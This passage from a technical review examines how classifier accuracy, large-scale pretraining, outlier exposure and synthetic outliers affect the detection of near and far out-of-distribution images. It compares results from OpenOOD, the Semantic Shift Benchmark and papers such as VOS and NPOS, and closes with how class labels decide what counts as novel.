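Averaged over six benchmarks, the maximum logit and ARPL+CS differ by only 0.03 points when both use the better training. Many of the gains credited to open-set methods may therefore have come from better classifiers. The 2018 figures come from another team's experiments, so the large jump in the first two rows may be partly due to other differences in the set-up.

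Vaze and colleagues base their explanation on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. With unlimited data, the usual training objective is lowest for a calibrated classifier. They infer that classifiers with lower test error should be better calibrated, and that low confidence should then be a better sign of a new class.

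But calibration only constrains confidence on the known classes. A perfectly calibrated classifier trained on cats and dogs could still label every fox a dog with 99% confidence. The network that Li and colleagues trained on airplanes, cats and trucks labelled 95% of its test images correctly but barely beat guessing at detecting dogs. The correlation is more likely to arise because networks that learn more detailed features do better at both classification and novelty detection, but a network may not learn such features when the known classes require little detail.

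### When higher accuracy doesn't help

In 2024, Wang and colleagues, a group that included two of the same researchers, wrote that OOD detection improves with accuracy on small datasets but worsens with it on large ones. They state this in one sentence without a correlation coefficient, and the plot that follows compares open-set performance with OOD performance, not with accuracy. Their ImageNet tables list the same accuracies for ordinary training and for ARPL, so the tables can't show how detection changes with accuracy.

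The two claims might be compatible if they concern different kinds of shift. On large datasets, Wang and colleagues use "OOD detection" to mean detecting covariate shift. A classifier that responds similarly to a drawing and a photograph of a dog will label more drawings correctly, but its scores will separate drawings from photographs less well. Higher accuracy could then accompany worse detection of covariate shift and better detection of new classes. This reading is a guess, because the sentence appears before the paper introduces its covariate-shift tests.

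Their small-scale experiments contain a clearer exception, in which higher accuracy came with worse detection on the easier tests. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier with Mixup, which blends pairs of photographs, raised accuracy from 95.45% to 95.81% but lowered the AUROC of the maximum logit on the six OOD datasets from 94.38% to 86.57%. On the four open-set tests, where the new classes resemble the known ones more closely, accuracy also rose slightly and AUROC rose from 90.32% to 90.65%.

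Results in OpenOOD v1.5 show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues tested seven ResNet-50 networks, each trained on ImageNet-1K with a different recipe, such as AugMix. Across the seven, the correlation between accuracy and the AUROC of MSP works out to 0.87 for the near group and 0.33 for the far group. Seven networks is a small sample, but the correlation was also stronger on the hard split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark.

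Accuracy may therefore predict near-OOD detection better than far-OOD detection, but the gains are modest. In those seven networks, one extra point of accuracy goes with about half a point of near-OOD AUROC. At that rate, accuracy would have to rise by about 18 points for MSP to do as well on the near group as it now does on the far group. This is a very loose extrapolation, because the seven accuracies span only three points.

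The relation between classification accuracy and novelty detection also weakens when the architecture changes. ViT-B and Swin-T, the two transformers in OpenOOD's tests, classify 81.14% and 81.59% of the ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 76.18% for ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues expected the transformers to detect better too but found no noticeable improvement, perhaps because most detectors suit ResNets better.

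### Pretraining on a larger collection

Pretraining a network on a large and varied dataset before fine-tuning it on the known classes has a bigger effect. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger version of ImageNet, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100. The new images came from CIFAR-10. The best earlier method had an AUROC of about 85% on this near-OOD pair.

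| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (BiT) | 87.01 | 81.71 | 81.15 |
| Larger ResNet (BiT) | 91.55 | 90.10 | 83.69 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.40 | 95.31 | 90.22 |
| Vision Transformer | 90.95 | 95.53 | 91.89 |
| Vision Transformer with a ResNet-50 front end | 91.71 | 96.23 | 92.08 |

The larger ResNet is slightly more accurate than the plain Vision Transformer but scores more than five points lower with the Mahalanobis distance and eight points lower with MSP. This is consistent with the weaker correlations across network families that Vaze and colleagues found.

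For the best network, the AUROC gap between near and far almost disappears. It scores 96.23% on CIFAR-10, 97.80% on house numbers, 99.03% on textures and 93.95% on scene photographs, the hardest of the four. The gap is still visible when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the new images. The detector then wrongly flags 19% of the known images if the new ones are from CIFAR-10 and 8% if they are house numbers.

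Fort and colleagues also tested how much a few example outliers would help. They trained a linear classifier on the network's feature vectors, with an extra class for each kind of outlier, and measured an image's familiarity by the combined probability of the known classes. One photograph from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes raised the AUROC from 96.23% to 98.70%, and ten from each raised it to 99.46%. Without first fine-tuning the network on CIFAR-100, they reached only 88.73% with one photograph per class.

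The test images belonged to the same ten classes as the supplied photographs, so the result applies to kinds of novelty that an operator has already seen and expects to see again. Fort and colleagues suggest this use for a system whose developers add each detected outlier to the next round of training.

To judge how hard the task is, one author did it by hand, looking at small batches of images and clicking on those that belonged to CIFAR-10. The average AUROC over three sessions and 3,780 images was 95.90%. This is close to the 96.23% reached by a network, but the network was tested in the opposite direction, with CIFAR-100's hundred classes as the known data. The author treated CIFAR-10 as the known data and had to remember ten classes.

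On comparable terms, the author was probably about as good as the best network or slightly better, although the network's AUROC of 98.52% was higher in the direction the author attempted. The author gave only yes-or-no answers, for which the AUROC is the average of the share of known images accepted and the share of new images rejected, so the author's average error was 4.1%. The network's average error was 5.9% at the threshold where it misses 5% of new images and wrongly flags 6.89% of known ones, though another threshold might lower this somewhat. One person's score is weak evidence of what a careful annotator could achieve.

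Some of the remaining errors are labelling mistakes in the dataset. The CIFAR-10 images that the CIFAR-100 network scored as most familiar included a fox labelled "cat" and a kangaroo labelled "deer". Fox and kangaroo are both CIFAR-100 classes, so the detector was right to accept these images.

### Had the networks already seen the "new" classes?

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K can expose a network to some of OpenOOD's near-OOD classes. The CIFAR pair has the same problem, because ImageNet-21K's thousands of categories surely include cats and trucks. When a network fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, which has no cat class, flags a cat as novel, it may be recognising an object from pretraining that is not among CIFAR-100's classes. A high AUROC would then be weak evidence that the network can detect objects it has never seen.

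Vaze and colleagues' Vision Transformer did not follow the trend between accuracy and detection, and they note that it had benefited from pretraining on classes from the "unseen" splits. To avoid similar overlap in their bird, car and aircraft tests, they pretrained on scene photographs.

Fort and colleagues vary the architecture, the pretraining labels and the length of fine-tuning, but none of their experiments removes the overlapping classes from pretraining. A Vision Transformer pretrained without labels reached an AUROC of 88.78%, compared with 93.05% for one pretrained with labels, although the two had nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-100. Pretraining with labels therefore seems to help. This is only a partial test of the overlap, because the network pretrained without labels still beat the earlier best of 85% and its pretraining images would have included cats and trucks.

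Exposure to the new classes is not enough by itself. The pretrained ResNet-50 in the table was trained on the same labelled collection, but it scored 81.71%, below the earlier best.

A benchmark of bacterial DNA provides the strongest evidence that pretraining can help without exposure to the test classes. The classifier must recognise ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the test uses 60 new classes discovered after 2016. Fort and colleagues pretrained a transformer to fill in missing letters in DNA sequences from the known classes and from unlabelled validation data, whose new classes date from 2011 to 2016. The test classes were in neither set. After fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 77.49%, compared with 64.75% for an earlier convolutional network, and accuracy was 89.84%, compared with 85.93%.

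Part of that gain may come from the change of architecture. Still, a 13-point improvement on unseen classes means that overlap can't fully explain the benefits of pretraining. Even with this gain, near-OOD detection in this field is far from solved, and performance remains below what MSP achieves on most image benchmarks.

Whether overlap between the pretraining data and the test classes matters depends on the use. An app that identifies 100 garden plants only has to reject plants that aren't on its list, so a pretrained model's knowledge of other plants is a legitimate advantage. A biologist looking for undescribed species needs a detector that works on species nobody has photographed or named. Splitting the classes by date of discovery, as the DNA benchmark does, tests the biologist's case as long as the pretraining data predates the discovery of the test classes.

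### CLIP and DINOv2 on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues extended the comparison to two models with much broader pretraining, CLIP and DINOv2. CLIP learned to match images with their captions, and they used it zero-shot, with the ImageNet class names and no further training. DINOv2 learned from unlabeled images, and they trained only a linear layer on its features. They compared both with a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K alone. All three used a Vision Transformer of the same size, and the detectors were MSP and the maximum logit.

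CLIP was substantially better than the ordinary classifier on the far group in both the standard and full-spectrum tests, but the comparison was inconclusive on the near group. One likely reason is that a texture matches none of the thousand class names well, while an unseen animal matches the name of a related animal. Zhang and colleagues caution that most existing detectors don't work with zero-shot CLIP and that more suitable ones may reveal a greater advantage.

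DINOv2 with a linear layer beat the ordinary classifier at detection on both groups in both settings, and also in accuracy. It is therefore better evidence than CLIP that broad pretraining improves near-OOD detection. The overlap objection still applies, because DINOv2's large set of unlabelled training images very probably contained many of the objects in the near group.

### Comparing an image with the names of unseen classes

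CLIP allows a different kind of detector, because it represents images and words in the same space. Fort and colleagues gave it two lists of names, one for the known classes and one for possible new ones. If $v$ is the vector for an image and $t_i$ the vector for name $i$, the similarity of the two is $s_i = v \cdot t_i$. Softmax turns the similarities into probabilities over both lists, and the novelty score is the total for the new names:

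$$S_{\text{names}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{new}} e^{s_i}}{\sum_{i \in \text{known}} e^{s_i} + \sum_{i \in \text{new}} e^{s_i}}$$

Suppose the known names are "cat" and "dog". With invented numbers, a photograph of a fox has a similarity of 22 to "cat" and 23 to "dog", and a photograph of a dog has 21 and 26. The table shows how the scores depend on the single name in the second list.

| New name | Similarity to fox photo | Score of fox photo | Similarity to dog photo | Score of dog photo |
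|---|---|---|---|---|
| mushroom | 18 | 0.5% | 15 | about 0% |
| wolf | 24.5 | 77% | 24.5 | 18% |
| fox | 26 | 94% | 24 | 12% |

The correct name works best. A related name also detects the fox but gives real dogs higher novelty scores. An unrelated name doesn't help.

The next table gives the AUROC that Fort and colleagues measured with and without the second list. For house numbers, the second list was the single word "number".

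| Known classes | New images | Known names only | Both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.49 | 94.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.17 | 94.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 93.05 | 99.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 96.90 | 99.95 |

With CIFAR-100 as the known data, using the names shrinks the gap between near and far from about 24 points to 5. The first two rows have the same final score because they use the same images and names, with only the labels "known" and "new" swapped. The detector is a classifier that sorts images between two lists of names, so it works only if someone has written down the right names. When Fort and colleagues made the second list from phrases such as "the opposite of" followed by each known name, the AUROC with CIFAR-100 as the known data was 61.37%, worse than with no second list.

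An operator who can't predict the new classes can use a long list of words for things other than the known classes. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) takes this approach, and its detector reaches an AUROC of 84.19% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which is between the two figures in the first row. The comparison is rough because the scoring rules differ and the versions of CLIP may too. It suggests that a general list provides only part of the benefit of knowing the new classes' names.

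Other results from 2025 and 2026 also show gains without closing the gap. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues added CLIP to a ResNet-50, which improved classification much more than detection. Full-spectrum accuracy rose by 20 points, but the average AUROC was slightly below what SCALE reaches on the ResNet-50 alone.

Even the much larger DINOv3-7B wrongly accepted 64% of the unlisted objects that Rozumnyi and colleagues found in ImageNet's own photographs. Its pretraining data probably included many similar objects, but it still needs the operator's list and the labelled examples to determine where one class ends and the next begins.

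## Can training on outliers teach a detector to notice subtle novelty?

A classifier's ordinary training data contain no examples from outside its known classes, so nothing in training rewards low confidence. Outlier exposure (OE) adds a varied set of such examples and trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on them, in the hope that it will do the same for new outliers, including those that closely resemble a known class. Training on real outliers has greatly improved far-OOD detection, but the gains in near-OOD detection depend heavily on which outliers are used.

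### How outlier exposure works

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, start from a finished classifier and train it a little longer on two streams of data. One stream holds known images with their labels. The other holds images of other things, which need no labels. With $K$ classes and $p_k(x)$ for the probability that the classifier gives class $k$, the training objective for a detector that uses MSP is

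$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\right]$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over all the classes. Suppose the classes are cat and dog, and the classifier assigns 99% probability to cat for a photograph of an orange. The second term is 2.31, and it would be 0.69 if the classifier gave each class 50%. Each training step computes both terms on a fresh batch, weights the second by $\lambda$ (0.5 for images) and adjusts the whole network to lower the total. After training, the detector scores inputs with MSP as before.

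The extra training reduces accuracy only slightly. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, it raised the classification error from 5.16% to 5.27%. At the threshold that catches 95% of outliers, it lowered the share of known images wrongly flagged from 34.9% to 9.5%. Training from scratch with outliers takes longer but did better on both measures, with a classification error of 4.26% and 6.2% of known images flagged.

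Hendrycks and colleagues took the outliers for their CIFAR classifiers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web photographs. Averaged over eight test sets, the AUROC of the CIFAR-100 classifier rose from 73.1% to 87.9%, but the results varied widely across the individual sets.

| Known classes | New inputs | MSP | MSP after OE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Random noise | 64.7 | 95.7 |
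| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 71.4 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 73.8 | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9 | 93.3 |
| 365 kinds of scene | 69 other kinds of scene | 61.5 | 63.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Other ImageNet classes | 72.8 | 97.9 |

With CIFAR-100 as the known data, Outlier Exposure (OE) improved detection of noise by 31 points but barely improved detection of CIFAR-10, the only near-OOD set of the eight. For the scene classifier, OE improved detection of unseen kinds of scene by less than two points.

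Two of the near pairs did improve. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, part of the gain probably comes from the many CIFAR-100 classes that are not very near. The jump for Tiny ImageNet is harder to explain. The same classifier also reached at least 98.5% on textures, house numbers and scenes but only 76.5% on random noise. It may have learned a difference in how Tiny ImageNet's cropped, shrunken photographs and the training outliers were prepared. That would help it detect any photograph from another source, but not noise.

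### Outliers that teach the wrong lesson

Training on outliers can fail if they are too easy to detect. Hendrycks and colleagues tried using known images distorted with noise as outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected other new inputs no better than before. A classifier can reduce the loss without learning about objects if a simpler cue separates the outliers from the known images.

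An outlier set can also be too narrow. Using CIFAR-10 as the outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved on MSP, even though CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. In another test, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers had an average area under the precision-recall curve of 78.5%. The average rose to 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50. Variety mattered more than quantity, since 50,000 images from the web collection did almost as well as the larger supply.

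Giving more weight to difficult outliers during training improved near-OOD detection on the hardest test sets, but it made the detector slightly worse at flagging noise. Training only on near outliers can therefore weaken detection of far ones.

The opposite failure occurs when some "outliers" really belong to known classes. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every image in the CIFAR datasets from the web collection, but this would leave other photographs of the same kinds of object. Suppose a CIFAR-100 classifier has leopards as 1% of its known images, and one outlier in 200 also shows a leopard. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the two terms pull the same kind of image in different directions, with weights of 0.01 and 0.0025. The best answer the network can give for any leopard is then

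$$p_{\text{leopard}} = \frac{0.01 \times 1 + 0.0025 \times 0.01}{0.0125} \approx 80\%$$

Mislabelled outliers lower the classifier's confidence on real leopards, which would otherwise be close to 100%. This makes real leopards harder to tell from new animals that the classifier is only slightly unsure about. The same happens with a correctly labelled outlier that the network can't distinguish from a leopard, such as a similar wild cat. Outlier exposure therefore helps with subtle novelty only if the extra training makes the network learn features that separate leopards from such similar animals.

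### Overlap between training and test outliers

OpenOOD v1.5 keeps the classes of training outliers out of the test sets, since overlap is the most obvious way to inflate the results. In the first version of the benchmark, some classes appeared in both, which Zhang and colleagues say "silently turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem". They built a new outlier set for the CIFAR benchmarks from the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet, using WordNet to remove 203 classes related to CIFAR. The remaining 597 classes appear in none of the test sets. For ImageNet-200, the outliers are the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K.

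| Known classes | MSP: near | OE: near | MSP: far | OE: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 94.82 | 90.73 | 96.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 88.30 | 77.76 | 81.41 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 | 84.84 | 90.13 | 89.02 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the eight-point gain on the near group of CIFAR-100 to training outliers that resemble Tiny ImageNet. The outliers and Tiny ImageNet both come from ImageNet, though they share no classes. On the far group, OE does worse than several methods that use no outliers, including the relative Mahalanobis distance (82.92%), nearest-neighbour distance (82.40%) and GODIN (85.67%).

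The average of 88.30% is even compatible with a loss on CIFAR-10, the other near set. An AUROC of 99.6% on Tiny ImageNet and 77.0% on CIFAR-10 would produce it, and the CIFAR-10 figure could be as low as 76.6% if the Tiny ImageNet figure were 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues measured a gain of 0.3 points on the same pair of datasets, which makes an uneven split plausible. Separate results for the two sets are needed to tell whether OE detects unseen classes similar to the known ones.

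Wang and colleagues tested the role of resemblance directly in 2024. They took feature vectors from a pretrained model, scaled to length one, and measured the average distance $d$ from each test outlier to its $K$ nearest neighbours among the training outliers:

$$\text{Dist} = \frac{1}{K\,|\mathcal{D}^{\text{ood}}|}\sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{D}^{\text{ood}}|}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d\left(Z_i^{\text{ood}}, Z_k^{\text{aux}}\right)$$

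Here $Z_i^{\text{ood}}$ is the vector of test outlier $i$ and $Z_k^{\text{aux}}$ is that of its $k$-th nearest training outlier. Detection worsened as this distance grew, and a second measure of the distance between the two sets gave the same result. In the small-scale tests, where OE scores close to the benchmark's maximum, the nearest neighbours of a texture or a scene were training outliers rather than known images. This was not consistently true in the large-scale tests.

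The training outliers' resemblance to the test set may therefore explain much of OE's reputation. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 300,000 random images in their small-scale experiments with YFCC15M, a collection of web photographs, the results did not match the originals. On a small open-set test with 20 Tiny ImageNet classes treated as known and the rest as new, OE slightly lowered MSP's AUROC, from 79.82% to 78.67%.

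The large-scale tests use the easy and hard splits of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. The next table gives the AUROC of the maximum logit on a ResNet-50 trained without outliers and with each of two outlier sets.

| Test | No outliers | Scene photographs | YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, easy | 80.28 | 82.42 | 79.37 |
| ImageNet, hard | 75.05 | 75.58 | 72.55 |
| Birds, hard | 79.33 | 73.83 | 70.28 |
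| Cars, hard | 82.24 | 78.69 | 71.34 |
| Aircraft, hard | 82.55 | 79.19 | 66.63 |
| Average of all ten tests | 82.71 | 78.88 | 71.51 |

The average includes two tests on corrupted and artistic images of known classes, which a detector arguably should accept, but OE also does worse on most of the tests with new classes. Scene photographs help a little on ImageNet, by two points on the easy split and half a point on the hard one.

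The drops in performance on birds, cars and aircraft are consistent with the idea that the training outliers were too easy. A network can learn to give scene photographs low confidence by detecting whether the picture contains a bird, which doesn't help it detect an unseen bird species. This explains why training on outliers didn't improve performance, but not why performance fell by five points. Perhaps the extra task makes the network learn less about the details that separate one species from another.

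These results are discouraging for an operator who doesn't know what novelty to expect, because the distance that predicts success depends on the test outliers, but they are more encouraging for an operator who does know. A plant-identification service, for example, could train on photographs of common plants outside its list. The few labelled examples that helped pretrained transformers so much work in a similar way.

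### Generating outliers at the boundary

Using real outliers requires scraping, curating or downloading them, as Salehi and colleagues note, and then removing any that show known classes. Several groups have instead tried to generate outliers just beyond the edge of the known data. *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (2018) describes the intuition that a model trained to be uncertain at the edge will also be uncertain about everything farther out.

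**Images from a generative adversarial network.** *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) trains a classifier together with an adversarial pair like the one Mukhoti and colleagues used, a generator $G$ and a discriminator $D$. The joint loss has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G}\left[\text{KL}\left(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p(x')\right)\right] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G, D)$$

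The middle term measures how far the classifier's predicted distribution on a generated image is from the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$, and it differs from the OE penalty only by a constant. It trains the classifier to give near-uniform predictions on generated images, and it trains the generator to produce images that get such predictions. The last term keeps those images close to real ones. In a toy example whose known data formed two Gaussian clusters, an ordinary generator filled the clusters, while this one placed its samples around their edges.

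*Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) objects that the classifier in the toy example had already trained on outliers close to the known data, so the generator only had to find regions that the classifier was already uncertain about. With a classifier that had not trained on those outliers, the generator could produce samples near the edge of the known data after much tuning, but they covered only part of it. The loss does not require full coverage. With cats and dogs as the known classes, a generator could satisfy the loss with images halfway between the two and never produce anything on the far side of the dogs. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) proposes moving each training example slightly outwards instead, which covers the edge more evenly in its two-dimensional plots.

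Real outliers also did better than generated ones when Hendrycks and colleagues compared them. On CIFAR-100, the average AUROC was 67.2% with MSP alone, 69.3% with the generator, and 77.9% after they fine-tuned the same network with real outliers. The 2017 experiments had found generated images better than some real outlier datasets, but a narrow dataset such as house numbers is a weak comparison.

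**Points in feature space.** Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, avoid generating images. Their method creates "virtual outliers" as feature vectors, which have far fewer dimensions than images. It makes the same bell-curve assumption as the Mahalanobis score. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pass a batch of known examples through the network and add their feature vectors to a queue for each class, removing the same number of old ones. Each queue holds 1,000 vectors.
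2. Compute the mean $\mu_k$ of each class from its queue, and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes.
3. For each class, draw 10,000 points from the bell curve with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and keep only the least likely one as a virtual outlier $v$.
4. Feed the virtual outliers into the final layer and compute the energy $E$ of each, as well as the energy of each known example $x$.
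5. Add the loss below, multiplied by a weight $\beta$, to the ordinary training loss and update the network.

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uncertainty}} = \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{-\phi(E(v))}\right)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{\phi(E(x))}\right)\right]$$

The function $\phi$ is a small network trained along with the rest of the model. The loss is low when $\phi$ is large and positive for virtual outliers and large and negative for known examples. At test time, the novelty score is $1/(1 + e^{-\phi(E)})$, a number between 0 and 1.

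Du and colleagues designed VOS mainly for object detectors, which locate and label several objects in one photograph. They trained one on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC and tested it on objects of other classes from COCO, a larger photograph collection. Changing only the source of the outliers gave very different results.

| Source of outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None, energy score | 83.69 |
| Regions of the training photographs without a listed object, chosen at random | 66.03 |
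| Noise added to known feature vectors | 68.02 |
| Images from a generative adversarial network | 83.67 |
| Pure noise as feature vectors | 85.98 |
| VOS | 88.70 |
| Real photographs, outlier exposure | 90.18 |

Du and colleagues say that regions from the training photographs gave poor results because they are close to the known data. Noise added to known feature vectors may fail for the same reason. Pure noise is easy to separate from known features and yields a smaller gain than VOS. Real outliers still work slightly better than VOS, even when photographs that overlap the known classes are carefully removed.

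**"Near the boundary" with many features.** The drawings that illustrate VOS are two-dimensional, and in two dimensions the least likely of 10,000 points clearly lies on the outskirts of the cloud. But a classifier such as ResNet-18 has 512 features. The next table assumes a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every direction.

| Dimensions | Distance of a typical draw from the centre | Distance of the least likely of 10,000 draws |
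|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| 512 | 22.6 | 25.3 |

In two dimensions the outlier is more than three times as far from the centre as a typical point, but in 512 dimensions it is only 12% farther. The squared distance in 512 dimensions is the sum of 512 squared values that average 1 each, so almost every draw lies close to $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$ from the centre. The same numbers hold for any covariance if distances are Mahalanobis distances.

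The small excess is also spread over all directions. In an average direction, the virtual outlier deviates by about 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 1 for a known example. An unseen species is more likely to deviate by several standard deviations in a few directions and look ordinary in the rest. VOS therefore trains a detector mostly on a kind of deviation that near-OOD inputs don't have.

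Virtual outliers also can't represent a feature that the network never learned, such as antlers for a horse classifier, because VOS introduces them only at the final layer. The network might still learn better features through the loss on known examples, but nothing in the training specifically encourages it to detect antlers.

*Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (2023), or NPOS, creates artificial outliers without assuming that the known feature vectors follow a bell curve. *OVOR* (2024), which uses the method in a model that learns new classes over time, describes the algorithm. The algorithm treats the known vectors farthest from their $K$-th nearest neighbour as the boundary, adds random noise to each of them to create candidates, and keeps the candidates that lie farthest from the known vectors by the same measure.

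*OVOR* also warns that NPOS can return points that lie inside the training data. Suppose there is one feature, the known examples are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and distance is measured to the second-nearest example. The boundary examples are 0 and 4. If the noise is +1, the candidates are 1 and 5. An algorithm that must keep two outliers keeps both, so it trains the detector to reject 1, a known example. More noise draws would make this rarer, since a draw of −1 would move 0 to −1, a better candidate.

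*Mixture Outlier Exposure* (2021) introduced MixOE, a method for fine-grained classes that blends known images with real outliers. An image made of 70% finch and 30% car has a training target of 70% "finch" plus 30% spread evenly over all classes, so the classifier learns to become gradually less confident as the outlier's share of the image grows. The blends are closer to the known data than the outliers are, but a finch with a half-transparent car over it doesn't look much like another species of finch.

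Diffusion models have made realistic outliers easier to generate than they were in 2017. Dream-OOD (2023) combines a diffusion model with the NPOS recipe. It trains an image encoder so that each photograph's feature vector points in the same direction as the vector that the diffusion model's text encoder gives its class name. It then uses nearest-neighbour distance to pick vectors at the boundary of the known data, adds noise to them, and keeps the results in the sparsest regions. Each remaining vector replaces the class name in a text prompt, and the diffusion model generates an image from that prompt. The classifier then trains on the known photographs, with the generated images as outliers.

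The generated images pass through the whole network, so they could teach its early layers something new, which virtual feature vectors can't do directly. But the prompt vectors for an unusual dog and a new animal may be almost the same. If the diffusion model generates an unusual dog, the classifier becomes less confident about dogs, as in the leopard example.

### How much synthetic outliers help on near shifts

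Most of the published gains are on far-OOD data or a different task. On CIFAR-10, VOS cut the share of outliers accepted (FPR@95) from 33.0% with plain energy to 24.9%, averaged over six datasets of textures, house numbers and scenes. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), a thesis that reprints the VOS paper, still leads with the result on object detectors, where VOS lowered FPR@95 by up to 9.36 points.

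OpenOOD v1.5 provides a like-for-like comparison on near-OOD images. The energy score is the natural baseline for VOS. NPOS trains a network without a final classification layer, so its closest baseline is probably nearest-neighbour distance.

| Method | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-100: near | ImageNet-200: near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 87.58 | 80.91 | 82.50 |
| VOS | 87.70 | 80.93 | 82.51 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 90.64 | 80.18 | 81.57 |
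| NPOS | 89.78 | 78.35 | 79.40 |

VOS adds between 0.01 and 0.12 points, less than the variation between training runs. It gains more on the CIFAR-100 far group, scoring 81.32% against 79.77%. NPOS scores one to two points below its baseline on every near group, but on the ImageNet-200 far group it scores 94.49%, 1.3 points above nearest-neighbour distance. MixOE, which uses real outliers, scores 80.95% on the CIFAR-100 near group, compared with 80.27% for MSP and 88.30% for plain OE. It also lowers the classifier's accuracy by about two points.

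The pattern fits the 512-dimensional example. Training on points slightly outside the known data in every direction helps a detector catch inputs that differ from that data in many ways, but hardly helps it catch inputs that differ in only one or two.

Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison only up to ImageNet-200. On ImageNet-1K, VOS and NPOS exceeded their computing budget, and the team left out OE because it is hard to find training outliers that don't overlap with the test classes. They also knew of no method trained on outliers that had succeeded at that scale.

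A newer generator would need to beat plain energy or nearest-neighbour distance on the same network and the same near sets, with results reported separately for each set. An operator who tests detectors on withheld classes should withhold two related groups, using one as training outliers and the other for testing. If detection improves only on the group used in training, the network has learned to recognise those classes, and the operator should not expect it to notice other unfamiliar ones.

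## When does a difference within a class become a new class?

An operator who tests a detector by withholding related classes relies on the labels to decide what counts as a separate class, and two operators can label the same photographs differently.

### One photograph, three answers

Take a photograph of a beagle and three classifiers whose training data contained no beagles.

| Classifier's labels | Correct answer for the beagle | New? |
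|---|---|---|
| dog, cat, horse | dog | no |
| hound, terrier, spaniel | hound | no |
| bloodhound, Saluki, Afghan hound | none of these | yes |

The photograph is identical in all three rows, so a score that depends on the photograph alone cannot be right for every classifier.

Hybrids are harder to place. Ahmed and Courville give the example of showing a liger, the offspring of a lion and a tiger, to a classifier trained only on lions and tigers. They think it should give each class a probability of 50%. An operator might reasonably want the system to accept the liger as a big cat or to flag it as new. The choice of score can decide this unintentionally, because an even split between two classes lowers the top probability but not the maximum logit. A blurred photograph of a lion could also produce an even split, so an operator can't identify a hybrid from the probabilities alone.

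Ahmed and Courville found such mixtures hard to collect, so they held out whole classes instead in their five fine-grained ImageNet tasks. With MSP, average precision was 21.5% for cars, where guessing gives 10%, and 18.6% for snakes, where guessing gives 11%. Adding the rotation task raised average precision by 5.3 points on CIFAR-10 but by only 0.1 points for cars and 1.7 points for spiders. Attending to the whole object probably helps less when the known and new classes have similar shapes.

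Some labels at this level also overlap. Ahmed and Courville rejected a beetle subset partly because "leaf beetle" and "ladybug" seemed to cover some of the same insects. Their car subset includes "sports car" and "convertible", and an open-topped sports car fits both labels. If "convertible" is the held-out class, a photo of that car could count as either known or new, so some of the errors on cars may come from images with no single correct answer.

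### What the labels let a classifier distinguish

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, try to replace case-by-case decisions with a property of the labelled training data. They assume that the inputs of each known class $i$ follow a bell curve with centre $\mu_i$ and the same spread in every direction. The Semantic Difference Space is the set of directions in which the class centres differ from each other:

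$$\mathcal{S} = \text{span}(\{\mu_1 - \mu_2, \ldots, \mu_{k-1} - \mu_k\})$$

The remaining directions, all at right angles to these, form the covariate space. Long and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that training shrinks a linear classifier's weights in the covariate space to zero. If two classes $a$ and $b$ have the same centre within $\mathcal{S}$,

$$\text{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}(\mu_a - \mu_b) = 0,$$

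the classifier produces the same distribution of outputs for both, however much they differ elsewhere.

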